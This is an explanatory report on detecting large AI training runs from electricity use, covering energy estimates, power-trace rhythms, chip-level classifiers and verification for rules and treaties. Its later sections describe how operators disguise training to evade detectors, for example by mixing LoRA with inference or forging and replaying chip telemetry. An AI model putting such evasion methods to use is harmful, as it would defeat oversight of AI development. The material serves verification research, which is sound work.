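# Electricity use as a signal for detecting large AI training runs

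## Why might electricity use reveal a large training run?

Power monitoring is a proposed way to find large AI training runs, or check what a data centre is doing, by measuring electricity use. It could work because training a leading AI model takes as much power as a small city for weeks, and power is easy to measure. A government could use it to enforce rules on domestic companies, and rival states could use it to check each other's compliance with a treaty. So far it exists mainly in research papers.

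An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and training is the long calculation that sets them. The computer runs data through the model, works out how wrong the output was, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Developers carry out the largest runs on tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI calculations, such as NVIDIA's H100), which work in sync for weeks or months. After training, the developer uses the finished model to answer users, which is called inference.

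Much of the electricity used by AI chips goes to inference, which means running trained models, rather than to training. Answering one query takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular model answers an enormous number of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of chips as a tool for AI policy, concludes that inference takes up most AI computing. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, reports that OpenAI and Google use similar amounts of power for training and inference.

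Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a rule applies. Regulators like these thresholds because they can apply them before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do, and because more computing has reliably produced more capable models. But a power meter can at most detect computing, which is only a rough proxy for capability. EPRI cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, and its training needed only around 3 MW, according to EPRI.

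### Where the idea comes from

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, proposed an early and unusually complete design for enforcing rules on AI training through the chips it runs on. The design was meant both for a regulator overseeing domestic companies and for states overseeing one another. At random moments, firmware on each chip saves a fingerprint of whatever model is in the chip's memory. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, and an inspector checks the fingerprints against those records. Governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can stockpile them in secret.

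That scheme does not measure electricity use, but it has gaps that make an outside measurement attractive. It needs trustworthy firmware, and companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the security features this requires. Shavit also saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing something else, such as climate modelling.

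Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. The US Commerce Department sent out a mandatory survey in January 2024 and that September proposed quarterly reports in the Federal Register (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's note, quotes the same two thresholds from the proposal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The order relied on companies to report their own runs and clusters, and it did not settle how anyone would detect a company that reported nothing.

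### Why a meter is hard to fool

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch uses energy to move a little electric charge, so the energy that goes into a machine limits how much computing it can have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) single out power among the physical traces of computing for this reason.

Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, which the data centre's operator has to remove. An aluminium smelter, by contrast, stores part of the energy it uses in the metal it produces. Removing the heat is difficult in AI data centres because the chips are packed so densely. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one cabinet of 72 recent NVIDIA chips uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry that much heat away fast enough, so liquid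 runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers or cooling towers release it outside the building. Observers can therefore measure either the electricity entering the site or the heat leaving it.

Electricity use can be measured without relying on the operator's software. Accelerators report their own power, temperature and utilization (telemetry), but the operator controls the chips that produce these readings and could falsify them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, suggest clamping a meter around an input cable instead. The verifier, an outside party that checks on the operator, would own the meter and secure it against tampering. The chips would need no new firmware, and the meter would measure old and new chips alike. However, it would measure only the electricity passing through that cable.

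### From operations to gigawatt-hours

Power is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, measured in watts, while energy is the total used over time, measured in watt-hours. A site that draws 130 megawatts (MW) for an hour uses 130 megawatt-hours.

How much energy does a run of 10^26 FLOP take, then? The sum needs three facts about the chip.

- **Peak speed.** An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.
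- **Utilization.** Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. EPRI gives 30–40% as typical. At 40%, each chip does about 396 trillion useful operations a second.
- **Power per chip, with its share of the site.** The chip's own rating is 700 W, but it sits in a server with processors, memory and fans. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, starts from a standard eight-chip server with a rating of 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, and finds that real jobs draw about 80% of that, so roughly 1 kW. Cooling and other site loads add 10–30% at a large AI data centre, on EPRI's figures. Taking the top of that range gives 1.3 kW.

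A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours if each chip performed 396 trillion operations per second. At 1.3 kW per chip, the run would use 91 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 3.3 trillionths of a joule per operation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days and draw 130 MW throughout, as much as about 108,000 average American homes.

Two comparisons suggest that the estimate of 70 million chip-hours is about right. Shavit's figures imply 28 million for the same run, but they assume that chips always run at full speed, and the 40% utilization used here accounts for the difference. For a real run, xAI's Grok 3, EPRI estimates roughly 4×10^26 FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s over perhaps 120 days, and the method here predicts 117 days. That agreement may be partly circular, since outsiders often estimate a run's computing from its chip count and duration.

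The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours | Energy | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% utilization, 1.3 kW per chip | 70 million | 91 GWh | 29 days at 130 MW |
| Same, 30% utilization | 94 million | 122 GWh | 39 days at 130 MW |
| Same, 50% utilization | 56 million | 73 GWh | 23 days at 130 MW |
| H100, 40% utilization, 1.5 kW per chip | 70 million | 105 GWh | 29 days at 150 MW |
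| B200, 40% utilization | 31 million | 56 GWh | 13 days at 180 MW |
| B200, 8-bit arithmetic at double speed | 15 million | 28 GWh | 6 days at 180 MW |

The utilization rows somewhat overstate the effect, because a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one. The 1.5 kW row uses EPRI's figure for the capacity a site needs per H100, which is higher than the average draw. The B200 is NVIDIA's next generation after the H100. EPRI estimates that it does 62% more computing per watt, and the table's figures are based on the assumption that the rest of the site scales with it. Simpler 8-bit arithmetic could in theory double the speed again, but EPRI doubts that developers would get the full doubling.

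The same amount of training might use 28 GWh or 122 GWh of electricity, even without any attempt at deception. Estimating the number of operations from a meter reading is also much harder than estimating electricity use from a known number of operations.

A training run's energy use is also easier to estimate than its power draw, because a developer can lower the power by using fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, the same run would draw 13 MW for about 293 days. EPRI cites research which found that a run longer than 14 or 15 months does worse than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over 15 months on H100s still takes about 8 MW. Parshall expects slower progress under a treaty that restricts AI, which would make runs of about two years worthwhile and reduce the power needed to around 5 MW. A developer violating the treaty could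 need even less by using newer chips for a similarly long run.

### How large the sites are now

EPRI estimated in August 2025 that the largest training runs drew 100–150 megawatts (MW) each, up from 22 MW for GPT-4 in early 2023. It expected them to reach 1–2 gigawatts (GW) each by 2028.

In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026, updated 6 November), the research group Epoch AI ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 follows at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. These are estimates of capacity based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of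 the true value. Actual draw can be lower, but the estimates exclude cooling and other overheads, which add roughly 20–40% at peak.

Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same computing).

A training run at the executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP no longer has to keep a very large cluster busy for a month. In 2023 the order's two thresholds described much the same thing, because its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, which would need about a month for such a run. The New Carlisle site can draw about 1,240 MW, including overheads. Even if its chips were only as efficient as H100s, the whole site could finish the run in about three days, or a tenth of its power could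 do it in a month while the rest served customers. Grok 4, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's listing at about 5×10^26 FLOP, would occupy the whole site for 15 days. High electricity use at a site this large is therefore not evidence of a training run.

### Three questions, two kinds of site

Discussions of power monitoring tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: where a large computing site is, what kind of work it runs, and how much computing it does.

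The first matters most for undeclared sites, whose existence or purpose the operator has hidden from the verifier. The verifier has no meter on the building and has to work from utility records, readings elsewhere on the grid, or heat. Parshall calls this the problem of completeness, meaning whether the verifier's list includes all the chips that could train a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats the size and power draw of AI supercomputers as a reason to think that governments can find them, but concedes that an operator might put one underground or inside another industrial plant. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more doubtful and prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

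At a declared site, the verifier knows the address and may attach a meter. The remaining problem is what Parshall calls correctness, or whether the chips do what their owner says. This requires checking both whether the chips are training a model and how many operations they perform. Kimpson and colleagues describe how training tends to alternate between calculation and communication about once a second. A meter might detect that rhythm, but it can be the same for a small run and a huge one. A month's total energy limits how many operations took place, but does not show whether they trained a model or answered customers' questions. To enforce a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP, a verifier would need to establish both for every site large enough to matter.

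In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell what kind of work a chip was doing from its power draw if a state was determined to cheat. They thought it would be more feasible if the verifier could temporarily see the operator's code and learn what the power draw of each kind of work looks like on that hardware.

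## What does a training run look like on a power trace?

A power trace is a graph of electricity use over time. A large training run usually appears as a high plateau with a dip every second or so. The dips occur because thousands of chips stop calculating at the same moment to exchange results.

Each pass through the training loop, called an iteration, uses one batch of data. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describe the steps:

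1. In the forward pass, each accelerator runs its share of the batch through the model and produces predictions. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, so power climbs close to the chip's rated maximum.
2. In the backward pass, the accelerator works back through the model to find the gradient, which gives the direction each parameter should move in to reduce the error. Power stays high.
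3. The accelerators then exchange gradients. Each one has processed only its own share of the data, so an operation called all-reduce adds up the gradients and gives every chip the total. The arithmetic units mostly wait while the data moves, and the chip's power can fall close to its idle level.
4. In the optimizer update, each accelerator uses that total to adjust the parameters. This takes only a few operations per parameter. Power jumps back up when the next batch begins.

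*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual accelerators ten times a second during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). The forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Many systems also run several forward and backward passes before each update, which adds smaller ripples on top of the plateau.

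Developers have reason to shorten the dip, because expensive chips sit idle during it. They can do so by sending some gradients while the backward pass is still producing others. But according to Choukse and colleagues, most jobs still have a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration, and no chip can move on until the slowest has finished.

### Why the dips add up

Suppose the power draw of each of N accelerators typically varies by *a* watts around its average. If they all rise and fall together, the total varies by N × *a*. If they vary independently, one accelerator's dip often coincides with another's peak, and the total varies by only √N × *a*. With 100,000 accelerators and 200 W of variation each, the total varies by 20 MW during synchronized training and by 63 kW, or 316 times less, during independent work.

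However, independent jobs rarely run on single chips. A model that answers users might run on eight accelerators working together. Counting each group of eight as one unit raises the figure for independent jobs to about 180 kW, still under 1% of the figure for synchronized ones.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. At a US national laboratory, they measured the power of training and fine-tuning jobs every 0.1 seconds on up to 16 servers, each with four H100s. The standard deviation of the power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as it should if the chips work in step. If the servers had varied independently, it would have grown fourfold from one server to 16, not sixteenfold. The test used at most 64 chips, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for 100,000.

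The best public evidence at full scale comes from Google. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) compares the company's ordinary data centres, which run tens of thousands of unrelated jobs at once, with clusters dominated by a few large training jobs. It reports power fluctuations of tens of megawatts on the training clusters that could repeat every few seconds for weeks or months. A Google chart reproduced in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) shows fluctuations of about 1.5 MW for a cloud data centre and 15 MW for an AI one.

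That is a factor of ten, far short of 316, possibly because ordinary jobs are not fully independent. If the two sites were of similar size, an average correlation of just 1% between machines would be enough to produce this result, because the total would then vary by about N × *a* × √0.01, or a tenth of the synchronized amount. The square-root rule therefore gives the minimum variation for a site running separate jobs, and real sites will vary more.

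### Ko and Zhu's model of the cycle

Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled this cycle mathematically in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effects on power grids. Kimpson and colleagues later used the same model to generate the training-run traces they tested their detector on.

In the model, iteration *i* lasts

T_i = 1 / (f₀ × (1 + ξ_i))

where f₀ is the run's basic frequency, somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second (Hz), and ξ_i is a random timing error with a standard deviation of 10%. Calculation fills 55–80% of each cycle. Communication fills the rest, and power during it is about 30% lower on average. The two power levels also shift a little from one cycle to the next, by around 5% of the peak, with faster noise on top.

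For example, a run with a one-second cycle might draw 100 MW during 0.7 seconds of calculation and 70 MW for the remaining 0.3 seconds, averaging 91 MW. In Ko and Zhu's model, fine-tuning has a slower cycle, at 0.3–0.7 Hz, and a deeper drop of about 80%. They apply that pattern only to the early part of a fine-tuning job, because power later stays high and fairly steady.

They took these values from other people's measurements because operators had not published data from the newest large sites. The 30% drop is modest compared with the fall almost to idle that Choukse and colleagues describe for a single chip, partly because a server's other parts can keep drawing power while its accelerators wait. In NVIDIA's GB200 servers, the accelerators account for somewhat over half of the power. Overlapping communication with calculation also makes the dip shallower. In *Data Center Developments for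 Flexible Generation Dispatch*, Fischer, Alden and colleagues found smaller ripples, of up to 16%, in public benchmark traces of H100 training. But those traces have one reading a second, which is too slow to capture a one-second cycle properly.

The model's frequency range for training may be too narrow. In the production trace that Choukse and colleagues analysed, the energy was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and they describe cycles as long as tens of seconds for some jobs. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of evidence on how data centres behave electrically, cites a year-long record from the Virginia utility Dominion with a rhythm of about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. That is below the model's range for training, though inside its range for fine-tuning, so a search confined to 0.5–1.5 Hz could miss it.

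The rhythm of a real run also drifts. The original model leaves this out, but Kimpson and colleagues added it, drawing on studies of large clusters. Overheated chips or congested network links can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours, because every chip waits for the slowest. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1–2%.

### Starts, checkpoints and failures

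A meter that is too slow to capture the iteration cycle can still record some longer features of a run. For example, the fine-tuning jobs that Vercellino and colleagues measured took about three minutes to reach full power while the software loaded the model and data.

During a run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure. During each save, calculation largely pauses and power drops. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that this pause typically lasts a few milliseconds. Wang and colleagues took readings only every 100 milliseconds and still saw a flat stretch of low power at each checkpoint, so the pauses on their machines must have been longer. Developers also stop training occasionally to test the model. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, total power varied between about 12 kW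 and 48 kW, mainly during these tests.

Failures produce larger changes in the trace. A network problem can idle the chips for up to a few seconds, and a crash removes the job's load until the operator restarts it from the last checkpoint. When a run ends and no other job is ready, the load drops and stays low. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote Meta's description of training Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,000 H100s, where pauses, start-ups and shutdowns could change power consumption by "tens of megawatts". The cluster's computing equipment had a capacity of about 30 MW, so a single event could involve most of it.

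A sudden drop is weak evidence that a training run has stopped, though. On 22 July 2026, a transmission-line fault in Virginia caused about 3,800 MW of data-centre load to switch to backup power, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. The equipment that protects the computers from poor-quality power caused the drop, regardless of what the computers were running.

### What people have measured

Single servers are easy to measure. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports on one server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kW. The server never drew more than about 8.5 kW, even in a stress test that loaded every component.

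| Work on the eight-chip server | Median power | Average accelerator utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | not reported |
| Training an image classifier, 512 images per batch | 4.68 kW | 36% |
| Training the same classifier, 4,096 images per batch | 6.26 kW | 77% |
| Training a language model (Llama 2, 13 billion parameters) | 7.92 kW | 93% |
| Stress test of accelerators and processors | 8.43 kW | 100% |

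The three middle rows are all training, but the highest average power among them is 69% above the lowest, so average power is weak evidence of the kind of work. Latif and colleagues took one reading a minute, so their data cannot show the iteration cycle.

Measurements of whole sites are much scarcer. Vercellino and colleagues note that the big cloud companies rarely disclose their loads, which the companies consider commercially sensitive. Their whole-facility profiles are simulations built from 0.1-second measurements of individual jobs. The simulations use one-minute steps, so they don't show the iteration cycle either.

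The rhythm should still be visible in the site's total power draw. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam explain that the server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the mains, so changes across a whole facility take at least about 50 milliseconds. This removes faster changes but leaves a one-second cycle mostly intact, unless the operator has installed equipment to smooth it.

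The Dominion record supports this, since its sensors were on the grid side of the data centres. It also shows that traces are easy to misread. Engineers first took the 0.40 Hz pattern for a grid stability problem, before long-term analysis showed that the computers' workload was causing it. Oscillations from a data centre can also have causes other than training. In a separate case, Dominion detected an oscillation at 14.7–14.8 Hz that lasted about two hours in an area full of data centres. The site's owner confirmed that it came from the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that carry computers through short outages.

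Reports of physical damage suggest that the swings are large where they reach the power equipment. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power specialists for the Bloomberg article *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. They described broken cranks on small gas engines and said that batteries used to smooth the swings had needed replacing within months or even weeks. One unnamed person said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site had developed cracks. These are personal accounts rather than measurements, and several of the people quoted sell equipment that would fix the problem. But the engineering concern is widely shared. Jenkins (2026) warns in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, a US Department of Energy article, that some of these oscillations could interfere with equipment at nearby power plants.

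Utilities have begun to limit how much a site's power draw can fluctuate. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, which serves part of the south-eastern United States, caps fluctuations at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The 100 MW run in the example above, with its 30 MW dips, would probably exceed that limit unless the operator smoothed the load.

### How inference differs

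A language model answers a question in two stages. The first, called prefill, processes the whole prompt at once, which takes heavy calculation and draws high power for a short time. The second, called decode, produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that power reaches its maximum during prefill and is often below half that level during decode. Some operators now run the two stages on separate machines, which reduces the swings in power.

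Decode could be mistaken for training if its power draw had a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues assume it doesn't, and model decode as noise without a fixed frequency, because servers add new requests and drop finished ones at every step. Wang and colleagues did find a rhythm in one kind of test, in which they kept a constant number of requests running and each group started and finished together before the next group replaced it. Power rose and fell over roughly the time it took to answer one request. Real users send prompts of different lengths at irregular times, which should break up the pattern on each server, and the fluctuations of unrelated servers would partly cancel out anyway.

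Power use for inference rises and falls with user demand over the day. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW inference site using request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was higher from Monday to Friday. The pattern faded when demand kept the servers at their limit for much of the day.

However, a daily cycle does not rule out training. The same researchers simulated a 10 MW site that ran thousands of small training and fine-tuning jobs a day. Its power use also followed a daily cycle, because people submit more jobs at certain hours. One long training run across a whole site would look different from both, because little would make its power draw fall at night.

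### Work that blurs the line

Some inference has no user waiting for a reply. A company might use a model to label millions of documents or to write training text for its next model. It can queue this work and keep the chips busy around the clock. When Vercellino and colleagues submitted large batches of prompts at once, the power draw of a four-chip server rose quickly to about 2.8 kW, around 80% of its rating. If a site did this for weeks, its hourly electricity record would be hard to distinguish from that of a training run. More frequent readings would help, because servers working separately don't need to pause at the same time, unlike those in a training run.

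Reinforcement learning causes the opposite confusion, because it is training that consists largely of inference. Developers use it after the main training run, for example to improve a model's reasoning. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common version. The model generates several answers to each prompt, the system scores them, and the training step adjusts the parameters in favour of the better answers. The new parameters then go back to the chips that generate the next set of answers.

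Writing the answers takes most of the time. In the jobs that *History Rhymes* (2025) describes, it took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. Answers vary greatly in length, and the training step has to wait for the longest. The first accelerator to finish sat idle for about 76% of the writing phase. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that more hardware does not fully solve this, because a few very long chains of reasoning still delay the training step. A power trace of such a job would probably start each cycle high, fall as more chips ran out of work, and end with a burst of ordinary training. These cycles would be slower and more irregular than those in Ko and Zhu's model.

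Newer systems remove much of that waiting. They write answers and train at the same time on separate hardware, as *ReFlow* (2026) explains, and the training step can use answers from a slightly older version of the model. In *CTRL* (2026), a single answer can even begin under one version and finish under another, with a limit on how out of date it may be. The chips that write answers therefore never need to stop all at once. If a 100 MW site uses 10% of its power for the training step, roughly in line with the time shares above, a 30% dip in that part is 3 MW, compared with 30 MW if the whole site were training in sync.

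Reinforcement learning may also make inference look more like training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to move inference onto larger groups of linked machines, whose power draw would rise and fall together more than it does now, but less than in training.

A laboratory's other experiments can also make a power trace harder to interpret. For the models covered by *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, development work accounted for 82.2% of all accelerator hours, and the final runs accounted for the rest. If many such experiments share a site, their power use fluctuates at different rhythms and the fluctuations partly average out, even though nearly everything on the site is training.

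The main training run could also become less synchronized. In asynchronous training, chips update the parameters without waiting for each other, so their power use no longer dips at the same time. Choukse and colleagues note that these methods can make the model less accurate or slower to learn, which helps explain why large runs still synchronize. But they urge developers to look for less synchronized methods to protect the grid. Developers could therefore weaken the signal without intending to hide anything.

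## Can sensors at the chip tell training from other work?

A sensor on a single accelerator avoids the averaging that blurs a whole site's power trace. Two experiments in 2026, one with the accelerator's own telemetry and one with a probe on its power cable, suggest that such a sensor can usually recognize training within seconds. Both classified 97–98% of short recordings correctly. When the experimenters disguised the training, detection rates fell, in the worst cases to below 50%.

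### Built-in readings

Operators manage NVIDIA's accelerators using a software library called NVML, which provides readings on each chip's condition. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, recorded once a second: power, temperature, how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Collecting them does not slow the chip down or reveal the operator's code, data or model.

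The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine models of accelerator, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that the researchers disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers used labelled recordings to fit a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of simple decision trees. The trees used 166 statistics from each 30-second stretch, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it followed a repeating pattern.

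The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs held back for testing. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It worked almost as well on five-second stretches of data as on 30-second ones.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 half-minute stretches, so a chip that only answered users' questions would set off about 88 false alarms a day if errors came at a constant rate. A verifier would need to wait for repeated alarms before acting.

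The method also worked on chips it had not been fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari left each of nine accelerator models out of the fitting in turn and tested on it. Accuracy was 100% for eight of them and over 99% for the B200. However, many of the same programs had run on the other chips, so this mainly tests transfer to new hardware rather than to new kinds of work. Variety in the fitting data also mattered, since classifiers fitted to a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

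The classifier uses patterns over time because measurements from a single moment are not enough to tell training from other work. In a separate test of 286 ways of running inference on an H100, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will remain a useful clue even as operators get better at disguising training. Because of the backward pass, training on a piece of text takes about three times as much calculation as running the finished model on it. But a power reading does not show how much text the chip processed. An operator could explain high energy use by claiming to have served three times as many users, and the verifier would need other evidence to check this.

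### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, by clamping a Rogowski probe around its supply cable. The probe is a coil that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, and it took 10 million readings a second (10 MHz).

The dataset contained 930 five-second recordings, ten of each workload. The workloads were inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 language models with 4–21 billion parameters, plus 25 non-AI tasks such as sorting and matrix multiplication. A random forest first separated AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It classified 97% of recordings correctly, including those of language models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

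The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training, since inference has no such step. During the update, the chip moves so much data through memory that its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Current drops briefly, and the remaining fluctuations are concentrated at lower frequencies than during the rest of the training cycle. The phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the data to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6%, so a verifier would not need such a fast probe.

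The test was harder than real monitoring because all the inference recordings were of prefill (prompt reading), not decode, and prefill uses the chip much as a forward pass in training does. It was also easier, because every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. Some large runs have cycles lasting tens of seconds, so a five-second recording of such a run could miss the update.

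### What happens when the operator disguises training

Both teams also tried to defeat their own detectors. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then refitted the classifier to recordings of them, ending up with 20 families of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 more recordings using four disguises.

The table gives the share of disguised training that each detector caught. The middle column of results is the most informative because a real operator might invent a method of disguise that the verifier has never seen.

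| Sensor and general type of disguise | Original detector | Refitted to other disguises | Refitted to this disguise too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry: changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| Telemetry: using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% | 100% |
| Telemetry: mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% | 100% |
| Telemetry: combined methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
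| Telemetry: methods using several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% | 100% |
| Telemetry: exploiting knowledge of the detector | not tested | 43–87% | 100% |
| Probe: breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe: slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe: mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Probe: mixing a lighter form of training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |

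The telemetry ranges cover different disguises, while the probe ranges show uncertainty across the 17 language models. The telemetry classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average for unfamiliar disguises, or 92.2% when disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier are included.

The lighter form of training in the last row is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. LoRA also accounted for the 43% result for telemetry. Because it adjusts so few parameters, the update is short and hard to distinguish from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp added a separate test for the brief drop in current during an update, which raised detection from 48–88% to 98–100% but caused some additional false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it up.

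LoRA adapts an existing model and restricts what the training can change, so it is a poor substitute for the long training run that creates a new frontier model. Verifiers do better at detecting training that adjusts all the parameters. The probe detected at least 99% of it under unfamiliar disguises, and telemetry detected 87% even when the evader knew how the classifier worked.

Rahman and Tajdari describe that last situation as a disaster for governance, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty, however, it might be normal. A state would probably want to inspect monitoring equipment that a rival installed in its data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call for extensive vetting of such sensors to protect secrets. The operator might then know exactly how the detector identifies training. Before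 the telemetry classifier was refitted, disguises based on this knowledge escaped it up to 94% of the time.

Disguises also slow training down. On the four language models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, disguised training processed 28–69% less training data per second than ordinary training of the whole model, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That could seriously deter a company in a commercial race, but perhaps not a government that expects a military advantage.

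Refitting a detector can also make it worse at recognizing permitted work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) rebuilt both versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their data and applied them to new recordings from the same type of chip and probe. The refitted version caught all three runs that combined training and inference on one chip, but it also flagged every recording of prefill as training. The original version flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the three combined runs. These results show that high accuracy on one set of recordings doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another, even with the same type of chip. They don't show exactly how the published detectors would have performed, because Kimpson's copies were somewhat less accurate and the new recordings were filtered differently.

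### Checking the work against a declaration

Kimpson also tested the approach that Scher and Thiergart had considered more feasible. The operator declares its work, the verifier records the chip's current while that work runs, and software flags any later readings that look different, so the verifier does not have to predict how an operator might disguise training.

The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The software learned only from decode, prefill and idle periods. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained disguised training. On a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. Kimpson did not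 test LoRA mixed with inference, which had caused the most trouble in the earlier experiments.

The method depends heavily on the original recordings. If they leave out a permitted kind of work, the software sounds an alarm whenever the operator does it, so the verifier notices the problem. A much greater danger is that the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the software missed one hidden run entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier would have to supervise the recording closely and then test the alarm on known examples of training.

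An alarm also shows only that the work differs from what the operator declared. In Kimpson's test, harmless, undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. A treaty could address this by requiring operators to declare all their work, but a busy data centre may run far more kinds of work than the three in this experiment.

### What each method must trust

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in tamper-evident log. An operator could also replay readings from an earlier, permitted job while training a model. A better classifier would not help, because the readings would be false.

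Rahman and Tajdari assume that this doesn't happen, and list three protections that their method would need against a dishonest operator:

- a way to read the counters that the operator cannot tamper with
- a digital signature on each reading, with protection against replay
- a secure start-up process, so that the operator cannot replace the monitoring software.

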